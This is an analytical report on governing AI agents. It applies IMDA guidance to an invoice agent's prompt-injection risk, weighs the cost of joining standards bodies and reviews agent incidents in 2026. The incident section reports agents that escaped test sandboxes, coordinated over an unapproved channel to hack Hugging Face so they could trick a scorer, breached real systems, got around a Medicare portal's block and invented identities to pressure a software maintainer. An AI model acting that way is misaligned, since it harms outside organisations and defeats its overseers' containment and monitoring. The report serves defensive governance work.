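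IMDA distinguishes between the actions an agent can take and its autonomy, meaning how much freedom it has in deciding how to reach a goal. IMDA also lists factors that make a failure more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make a failure more likely, such as a complex task or contact with outside systems. Most of these factors apply to the invoice agent. It reads e-mail from strangers and makes payments that are hard to recover, and the wholesaler can't fully inspect it because it belongs to another company.

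Some tasks don't need an agent, and IMDA suggests fixed workflows for those. Checking that an invoice's total matches the purchase order is simple arithmetic, so the wholesaler leaves it to ordinary software and keeps the agent for reading invoices, which arrive in dozens of different layouts.

### Matching permissions to risks, owners and controls

The wholesaler can take the names of most risks from published lists. OWASP's entry on goal hijack covers an instruction hidden in an invoice, and IMDA's categories include erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and data breaches. It also has to look at combinations of permissions. The invoice agent can both read strangers' e-mail and edit bank details, so it might follow an instruction in a stranger's e-mail to change those details.

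The first version of the wholesaler's list might look like this:

| Risk | Owner | Control | Test | Reason for a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains a planted instruction | Finance director | A person approves every new payee | Send test invoices with harmless planted instructions | An approval request that nobody can explain |
| The agent misreads an amount | Head of accounts | Ordinary software checks the total against the order | Use unusual layouts and currencies | A rise in mismatches |
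| The agent pays an invoice twice | Head of accounts | The payment system rejects repeated invoice numbers | Interrupt the bank connection halfway through a batch | Any duplicate payment |
| The agent reveals a supplier's bank details | IT manager | The agent can't read stored account numbers | Ask it by e-mail for another supplier's details | An alert about unusual access |
| The supplier changes the model | IT manager | The contract requires advance notice | Repeat all the tests | Every model update |

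IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. In a company of 80, one person may hold several of these roles, but each row should still have a single owner with the authority to stop the agent. The contract with the agent's supplier has to cover the rest, including who keeps the logs and how quickly the supplier must report a problem.

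IMDA advises companies to prefer limits enforced by software over instructions in the agent's prompt. A planted instruction may cause the agent to ignore a prompt rule such as "never pay a new supplier without approval", but a payment system that blocks unapproved payees will still block them. IMDA also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments. The wholesaler requires approval only for new payees because a clerk who had to approve 3,000 payments a month would probably stop reading them. If nobody is available to approve a new payee, the payment waits.

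In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources chooses which employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may pay out. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent works only with reference numbers, and the hardware blocks any action outside the limits. This is the company's own description and includes no failure rates, so it is stronger evidence that such controls can be built than that they work. The wholesaler could copy at least the monthly cap at little cost.

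### Testing the agent

If a fifth of planted instructions succeed, a test with twenty invoices has about a 1% chance of missing the problem. IMDA recommends repeating tests with varied data, and the Berkeley researchers also want companies to test agents under pressure, such as during a partial system failure or close to a deadline. A good test for an invoice agent would simulate the last day of the month.

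The tests should examine the steps the agent takes as well as the final payment, because an agent might prepare a correct payment after opening personnel files it had no reason to read. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that testing outputs alone is insufficient for this reason, and that assessors should look at how an agent plans, chooses tools and changes its surroundings. It also says that principles have to become enforceable limits before a risk framework can work.

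A trial by Google and several Singapore government agencies shows the value of looking at the steps. They tested a computer-using agent, partly on helping citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent put personal details into an application that didn't need them. Judging by its logged reasoning, it had sometimes assumed it should pass on everything it knew, which gave the testers an idea of what to fix. However, IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so the wholesaler should also check the record of actions.

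### When to review the list

The wholesaler should decide in advance which events will make it reopen the list, since busy people tend to explain away warnings. IMDA suggests reviews after changes to the model, its tools or the business, and after unusual behaviour or new legal requirements. The Berkeley researchers add that after shutting an agent down, a company should investigate the root cause before restarting it.

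The people who approve payments need monitoring too. IMDA recommends measuring how often they reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take. If the clerk has approved 300 new payees in a row, at four seconds each, she is probably no longer checking them. But a very low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is doing well, so the wholesaler can occasionally add a fake payee to see whether she catches it.

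New versions of the guidance are another reason for a review. IMDA published its first version in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 added risks from several agents working together, advice to consider system complexity and the use of outside suppliers, and the measurements of human approval. A wholesaler that had built its list in January would have had to add the row about its supplier's model changes and start timing its clerk. Noting beside each row which document and version it came from would make updates much faster.

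### When a completed list replaces testing

Suppose the finance director confirms that new payees need approval and ticks the first row, but the payment system recognises payees by name. A planted instruction to change an existing supplier's bank details would then send money to a fraudster without triggering an approval request. If half of the attempts took this form, the control would prevent 45% of the losses instead of 90%. The company could fix this by treating changed bank details as a new payee. One well-designed test invoice would have revealed the problem, which was not apparent from the list alone.

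Companies can also fill in a list from their suppliers' documents, which often contain little about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of 30 agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a document describing a system's abilities and safety) specific to the agent. Some suppliers may have run tests they didn't publish, or may have published more since. The wholesaler should ask for the results and, if it doesn't get them, write "unknown" in the row and run its own tests.

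A shutdown procedure can also be unusable in practice. IMDA warns that when agents take over basic work, employees may forget how to do it by hand. If nobody at the wholesaler can still pay 3,000 invoices a month without the agent, the finance director will hesitate to switch it off, even if the list authorizes her to. A practice day without the agent once or twice a year would test whether employees can still do the work.

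Finally, a list made from published guidance contains only risks that somebody has named. IMDA recommends some human review of agents' activity to catch behaviour that nobody anticipated. At the wholesaler, the head of accounts could read the complete logs of twenty randomly chosen payments each month. This would take an afternoon and might be the most useful part of the exercise.

### What a six-month head start is worth

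As a member of a standards body, the wholesaler might have learned about the new-payee control before it was published. To estimate the value of that, suppose that one payment in 1,000 involves an invoice with a planted instruction, and that a fifth of these instructions succeed. The wholesaler makes 36,000 payments a year, so it would face an average of 36 planted instructions, of which 7.2 would succeed. If each success costs $4,000, the expected loss is $28,800 a year. Requiring approval for new payees would save $25,920 a year if it prevented 90% of this loss.

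If the wholesaler learns of the control six months early by joining, it saves half of that, or $12,960. Membership would cost $23,000, assuming a $5,000 fee and a tenth of the time of an employee who costs $180,000 a year, so the wholesaler would lose about $10,000 by joining. With the same rates and costs, a company would break even at about 5,300 payments a month.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one of them at a time.

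| Assumption | Value of the head start | Payments a month needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12,960 | 5,300 |
| The fee is $10,000 | $12,960 | 6,500 |
| Approvals cost $6,000 a year in staff time | $9,960 | 6,900 |
| A free public draft appears two months after members see theirs | $4,320 | 16,000 |
| There is also a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million | $21,960 | 3,200 |

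Free drafts reduce the value of joining more than any other factor. In the table, the public draft cuts the head start from six months to two. In reality, the wholesaler would have had no head start on this control, because advice on human approval was already free. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's launch announcement, named payments as a source of new risk and recommended checkpoints for human approval.

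The starting case also assumes that the wholesaler would do nothing for six months while it lost money. With about seven successful instructions a year, the first would come after about seven weeks on average, and the chance of none in six months is only about 3%. If the wholesaler introduced approvals immediately after the first loss, the early warning would have saved it only about $3,500. But it might not notice a fraudulent payment of $4,000 until the real supplier complains.

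Rare losses are different because learning about them from its own experience is expensive for a company. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent sends $2 million to a fraudster's new accounts in a single batch. This adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss. If approvals prevent 90% of it, six months' warning is worth another $9,000, which brings the total close to the cost of joining. The true value may be higher, since losing $2 million could bankrupt a company with 80 employees. But nobody knows with confidence whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, and at 0.1% the extra value would be only $900.

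Members can also influence the text of a standard. If a draft required a person to approve every payment, the wholesaler's 3,000 monthly payments would take 100 hours to approve at two minutes each. Requiring approval only for new payees would take 10 hours a month, assuming 100 new payees at six minutes each. At $50 an hour, the narrower requirement would save $54,000 a year. If having an employee on the committee makes the narrower wording 10 percentage points more likely, that influence is worth $5,400 a year, provided that customers or insurers would hold the wholesaler to the standard.

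A calculation that favours joining may hold for only one year. The company pays the fee and staff costs every year, but it gains a head start only when the body is working on a control that the company needs and doesn't have.

### Reading, commenting or joining

The $5,000 fee in the example is what the Agentic AI Foundation charges companies with fewer than 100 employees that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Few small companies would qualify for it. A newcomer to the Linux Foundation pays $10,000 if it has fewer than 100 employees and $95,000 if it has 5,000 or more. The count includes everyone employed by the ultimate parent company, so a small subsidiary of a large group pays the large group's rate. The top tier costs a newcomer $370,000 and has eight places. The foundation's focus may be a bigger problem for the wholesaler than the fee, because the foundation works mainly on protocols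 and is unlikely to discuss who should approve a new payee.

Formal standards work can be cheaper. INCITS, whose AI committee prepares the US position in SC 42, charged $2,275 for a year on a technical committee in 2024, including access to the corresponding international work. According to INCITS's *Membership Info*, a single fee covers one main representative and any number of alternates from an organisation, so two or three employees could share the job. With this fee, the break-even point in the example falls only to about 4,700 payments a month, because most of the cost is staff time.

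A tenth of a full-time job is roughly half a day a week, or 22 days a year. Someone who mostly listens might need less time, while someone who edits a draft would need much more. Reading takes far less time, and the wholesaler can stop whenever it likes. The next table uses invented numbers of days, at $800 a day.

| | Reading | Commenting | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fee** | Usually none | Usually none for a public draft | $2,275 at INCITS in 2024; $10,000 for a small newcomer at the Agentic AI Foundation |
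| **Staff time** | Four days a year ($3,200) | Three more days for each draft ($2,400) | About 22 days a year ($18,000) |
| **What the company gains** | Published guidance and public drafts | A chance to correct a requirement that wouldn't work | Earlier drafts, private conversations and a continuing say |
| **Whom it suits** | Most companies that only use agents | Companies with a specific objection or useful experience | Suppliers of agents, and users with very large exposure |

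Companies probably overlook commenting more often than any other option. IMDA has a free online form for feedback and case studies, and may include submissions in the next version. The wholesaler could report that a rule about new payees needs to mention changed bank details. Writing this up would take an employee perhaps a day and would help other companies. A comment like this is more likely to change the text than a general complaint about burdens, because the drafters can use it directly.

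Joining is much better value for the company that supplies the agent. If the supplier has 500 customers like the wholesaler and learns of a control six months early, the same $12,960 applies 500 times, or almost $6.5 million in total, while membership still costs around $23,000. The supplier won't receive all of that money, but safer agents should help it keep its customers. The wholesaler could therefore ask its supplier which standards bodies it participates in, who attends, and which product changes resulted. If the supplier can't name any, its membership probably isn't helping the wholesaler much.

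## Did published guidance foresee the agent incidents of 2026?

Guidance published before the summer of 2026 described the general type of failure behind that year's agent incidents, but it gave developers little specific help with preventing it in their own tests. In at least two of the four best-documented cases, the organisation already used a suitable control elsewhere but had not applied it to the test that went wrong. A close reader of the guidance would have known that an agent might break rules to finish a task, but would probably not have expected hundreds of agents to do so together.

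### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. Over several days, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of ways to pass the test. They obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other online services.

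About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

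Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI and the outside investigators published fuller reports on 26 August.

The outside inquiry, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), was narrow. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and their remit also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of what it knew beforehand and which safeguards might have worked.

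That account is easier to believe because it is unflattering to OpenAI. A team at the company noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

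### Three organisations breached during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The earliest incidents happened in April.

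Irregular, a security company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. While looking for their fictional targets, the models found real systems. In the most serious case, they extracted login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached the internet during tests at Irregular that were meant to be isolated.

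Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). That seems right about how the models got online, but it's less convincing for four of the six runs, in which the oldest model continued the attack even though its reasoning showed that it had recognised a real company's systems. The newest of the three models stopped when it found similar evidence, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

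### The UK institute's runs

In July, the British institute AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

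AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents therefore did not escape from anything. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, and others who were affected. It published its report in early August.

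Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figure of eight per cent of runs doesn't necessarily indicate a high failure rate. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began on 18 June (19 June in Australia) with a research task, not a hacking test. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation when a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*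 reports that the agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the health portal, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Staff first looked at the e-mail about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it a week after that. The prime minister announced the breach in late September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

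The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But in October, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A lack of outside complaints is therefore poor evidence that a developer's agents have behaved well.

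### What the guidance had said

The closest match among earlier documents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, wrote it with counterparts in the other countries of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance: Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced the document's release on 1 May, seven weeks before the Medicare breach. It was the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

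The agencies warned of "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In their example, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warned that agents may behave differently during evaluations and may bypass instructions to achieve their objectives, which describes much of what happened in July.

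The table compares each case with guidance that was public when it happened. The May guidance came out after the first of Anthropic's incidents, so the table compares that incident with earlier documents.

| Case | Guidance already public | Did it name the failure? | How high did the failure rank? | Did it offer a suitable control? | Did the organisation help to write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
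| **Anthropic's tests**, from April 2026 | CoSAI's principles (July 2025); OWASP's list for agents (December 2025) | Partly. "Rogue agents" comes close, but these models mostly took real systems for part of a test | Tenth of ten in OWASP's list | Yes, in general terms: firm limits, isolation and reliable logs | Anthropic was a founding sponsor of CoSAI |
| **Medicare portal**, 18 June 2026 | Five Eyes guidance (1 May 2026) | Yes, as specification gaming | In the third of five groups of risks | Partly. Monitoring applied, but narrow permissions are hard to set for an agent that needs the open web | No, government agencies wrote it |
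| **Hugging Face**, July 2026 | Five Eyes guidance; CoSAI's principles | Yes, but not on this scale | In the third of five groups of risks | Yes: isolation and monitoring | OpenAI was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, but not an author of the Five Eyes guidance |
| **AISI's runs**, 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's own sandboxing guidelines; Five Eyes guidance; OpenAI's first statement (21 July 2026) | Yes | OpenAI had just called its own case "unprecedented" | Yes: fit the sandbox to the design of the test | Yes, AISI wrote the sandboxing guidelines |

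The last column may overstate the part that OpenAI and Anthropic played, because a company can sponsor a body without writing its text. AISI's case is clearer because it had itself written advice on this subject and still had an incident, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

The order of the risks is weak evidence too. The NSA, one of the American co-authors, lists behaviour third, after excessive privileges and poor design, but the agencies never said that the order reflected importance, and they gave behaviour about as much space as privileges.

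### Did the guidance concentrate on attackers?

One explanation for the gap is that the guidance was written mainly with outside attackers and companies that deploy agents in mind, while these failures began with the agents themselves during tests. The examples in the Five Eyes guidance support this. It illustrates the risks of privileges and of poor design with a malicious outsider who takes over a component that the agent relies on. Even in its example for behaviour, the agent is following the instructions of a malicious insider, who asks it to delete security logs along with its normal software-update work.

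The same emphasis affected how readers understood OWASP's list. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), a security vendor's summary, describes rogue agents as "compromised" agents that act against their original purpose. A reader of that summary might assume an attacker is always involved, but there was no attacker in the Replit case that Sotiropoulos and colleagues gave as their example of a rogue agent.

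Other documents contradict the explanation, at least in its simple form. The Five Eyes agencies addressed organisations that design and develop agents as well as those that deploy them. Developers had also published their own evidence. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models described a hacking test in which the target failed to start and the model used a misconfiguration in the test infrastructure to get the answer another way. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, but it was an early and much milder version of what happened in 2026.

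METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, is stronger evidence against the explanation because it dealt directly with misbehaving frontier agents. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary, agents had cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and about 25 of 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deceptive behaviour. Such a summary may contain errors, including in these figures, but people who followed AI safety research had clearly read before July about agents that cheat in tests.

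Failures also happened outside tests. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. It was running a routine errand for an ordinary user, so companies that deploy agents but don't develop them also need to worry about this type of failure.

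The explanation is therefore about half right. Published guidance had named agent-caused failures, and some of it had examined them in detail. But the standard security documents gave poor examples of them, and the best evidence was in research reports that a company's security team might never read.

### Did a warning from one organisation reach the next?

The order of events is a more direct test of early warning than the wording of the documents. OpenAI's team saw the first signs in late May. OpenAI could have told Anthropic through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but whether it did is not public. Anthropic says OpenAI's public statement of 21 July prompted its review, and mentions no private warning.

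Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A warning in late May could not have prevented the April breaches, but it might have prevented any later ones, and the victims would have learned of the breaches sooner.

AISI's experience was less encouraging. Its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's statement. The day before, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the Hugging Face case that recommended isolating agents, monitoring them continuously and giving them minimal permissions. OpenAI had also described its agents going to extreme lengths to solve a test, which was a reason to look again at tests with open internet access. AISI may have thought its own situation was different because its agents had internet access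 by design, while OpenAI's had broken out of an isolated environment.

### Not foreseen, not usable or not applied

Guidance can fail to prevent an incident in three ways. It may not have identified the risk. It may have identified the risk without providing something people could use, such as a test or a specific control. Or it may have provided a control that the organisation did not apply. Each incident involved its own mixture of these failures.

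#### Hugging Face

OpenAI applied one recommended control by isolating the test environment and checking the isolation, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. It did not use the second line of defence, monitoring, in these evaluations, although it already had software that monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

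This claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the response to the observations of late May was insufficient. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

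The cooperation between agents is the part that published guidance most plausibly failed to foresee. The Five Eyes agencies had warned that interactions between agents could become unstable, but they were describing systems in which agents are supposed to interact, and OpenAI had set up most of these agents to work alone. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher and one of the outside investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

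#### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's case mostly involved controls that nobody applied. Checking that a supposedly offline machine is offline doesn't require a theory of how AI agents behave. Anthropic lists this check, live monitoring and more thorough transcript reviews among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The misunderstanding with Irregular suggests that neither company had clear responsibility for the check.

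Reviewing transcripts would have worked only on a large scale. Reading a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have given Anthropic about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six bad ones. Reading 10% would have raised the chance to about 47%, but no team could read 14,000 long transcripts by hand. Advice to "review the logs" therefore isn't much use to a developer without software that does most of the reading.

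#### AISI's runs

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to prevent this incident. It left them out here because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted realistic conditions. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

This also points to a weakness in the guidance. It tells evaluators to fit the sandbox to the test but leaves them to decide what fits, and a decision that was right for one model may be wrong for the next. A more usable rule would require evaluators to justify internet access again whenever they test a more capable model. AISI now says it will no longer treat internet access as the default, but as something to justify actively.

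#### The Medicare portal

The best explanation for the breach itself is that published guidance had foreseen the risk but had not given usable advice. The Five Eyes agencies recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and research into public spending must have looked like one. The usual advice about permissions concerns a company's own systems, but here the agent went wrong on somebody else's. OpenAI would have needed a rule that an agent stops when a website refuses it access, and a test of whether it does. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI has published much less about the Medicare case than about the Hugging Face one.

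The late notification is simpler to explain, because telling the owner of a computer about a break-in was normal practice in cybersecurity long before AI agents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's statement that there is no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears in training, evaluation and deployment. That may be true of reports to the public, though not of notices to owners.

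### A test that the guidance could have included

In all four cases, at least some of the agents had run into an obstacle. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message channel. Some of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their fictional target. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which made the task look impossible by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The Medicare portal had rejected the OpenAI agent's request.

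This suggests testing an agent by giving it a task that it can't complete within the rules and seeing whether it stops, asks for help or breaks them. The Berkeley researchers' advice to test agents under pressure came close to this. A company could also run such a test on a rented agent, as long as it uses fake data in an isolated environment. OpenAI is now training its models to identify broken tasks and to stop safely or ask for clarification.

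Such a test would not show why a model misbehaves. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the main model in the Hugging Face attack more likely to use similar methods later. METR has called for independent investigators to examine such root causes and whether a developer's planned remedies would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that rents an agent can't investigate these causes or assess the remedies itself.

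### Hindsight and the incidents that never happened

The guidance looks more prescient in hindsight than it was, because a 30-page catalogue of risks will contain a passage that fits almost any later incident. After both the Hugging Face attack and the gym booking, the Australian Signals Directorate pointed readers to its own May guidance. The guidance did match the incidents, but the directorate was judging its own work. The examples about malicious outsiders and insiders would probably have led most readers in May to prioritize other risks.

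Hindsight can also make the guidance look worse than it was. The agencies had advised organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment ahead of efficiency, in a passage that AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* reproduces. A developer that had taken this advice seriously would have watched its evaluations more closely, even though nobody had predicted the details of the incidents.

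The result also depends on which cases are compared. These four are well known because the organisations found them and published reports. Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures in September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and including those might change the result. The list also leaves out any incidents that guidance prevented.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can prevent such incidents. When OpenAI repeated its evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Both companies are making claims about their own products, but the claims are consistent with the four cases, which all involved agents without the usual safeguards.

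Ordinary security practice also limited the damage. The maintainer in AISI's case did not accept the malicious code without reviewing it, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases worse harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. A less careful maintainer might have let the agent's code into software that other people use. If the agent had given up a step earlier, there might have been nothing to report, so nobody could have counted it as a success for the guidance.

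## Who takes part, and can the process keep pace with agents?

Companies and consultancies supply roughly half of the experts on the European committee for AI standards, and a few large companies can spend far more time on the work than anyone else. Formal standards also take too long to write to be a good place for detailed rules about agents, whose abilities can grow many times over while a committee is drafting. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, because bringing in newcomers slows a committee down, and taking shortcuts leaves less time to hear from them.

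### Who sits on the committees

ITU's 2025 governance report states that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while staff of large technology companies attend "up to 80 hours a week". The figure comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* by Roberts and Ziosi (2025), who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One of them said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. The figure is therefore one person's impression, not a measurement of attendance. The general claim has better support, since the interviews found the same three groups underrepresented because of the cost and time involved.

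CEN-CENELEC doesn't publish a list of members for its AI committee, JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources. In *Bias baked in* (2025), it reported finding 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
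| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

In February 2026, however, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission holds no official statistics.

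The way consultants are classified may explain much of the disagreement. Companies and consultancies make up 55% of Corporate Europe Observatory's count. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the companies' share would fall to 38%, and members from outside companies would have a comfortable majority. Consultants don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which way of counting is fairer.

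Neither source is very reliable. ITU says the committee has more than 300 experts, so the LinkedIn search may have found fewer than half of them, and consultants have a business reason to advertise their membership. The questionnaire's results are on a password-protected platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered.

National committees matter more for the final votes, and some publish their membership lists. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry has more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society has 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones.

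ISO and IEC's committee, SC 42, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that richer countries sent much larger delegations and that poorer ones often abstained. ISO doesn't count abstentions, so when a country abstains because it lacks the staff to study a draft, the others make the decision.

### How a company influences a draft

Few committee members write the standards. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing.

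Working groups often start without a draft and ask for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and others then have to argue for changes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, pointed out that the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for that company to follow. For example, a supplier of agents might propose that customers set all payment limits themselves because its product already works that way. The proposal could be reasonable, but a small customer would want someone in the working group to ask what happens if a customer sets no limit.

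Large companies can also take part through several countries at once, since a company with offices across Europe can join the national body in each country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries whose very similar opinions looked like consensus, but who turned out to "all have the same line manager".

Heading a national delegation gives a company indirect influence. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, so Microsoft can't dictate the delegations' votes. But the head attends every meeting, knows the history of each dispute and can ask questions when they matter most.

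Newcomers need a long time to catch up. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that it takes more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which would leave a newcomer less than six months to be effective on a two-year project. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

It is harder to show that all this changes what standards require. Many of the critics are anonymous, and some opposed the large companies in the committee. The best-documented dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US companies pushed JTC 21 to use it for the quality-management requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable, partly because of its concept of risk, and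 JTC 21 wrote a separate one. But the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

The disagreement about how to define risk matters for agents. ISO's definition concerns risks to the organisation, while the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. In the 2026 incidents, much of the harm fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, and a developer that considered only its own risks could have given this harm too little weight. The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition until it came up in the European committee, where it had to support a law.

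### Do the largest companies belong there?

The Commission responds that developing standards requires technical and industry expertise, and that private companies are the main users of standards. It decided against applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standards-setting because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

This argument is even stronger for agents, because most of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 comes from the logs of the organisations that ran the agents. A committee without those organisations would have to guess what happened in the tests.

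However, the companies that attend most do not always have the best evidence. In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal bodies. They said it had no tradition of taking part and that such companies preferred faster-moving groups. A company that does attend may also withhold its incident data, for the same legal reasons that discourage other kinds of reporting.

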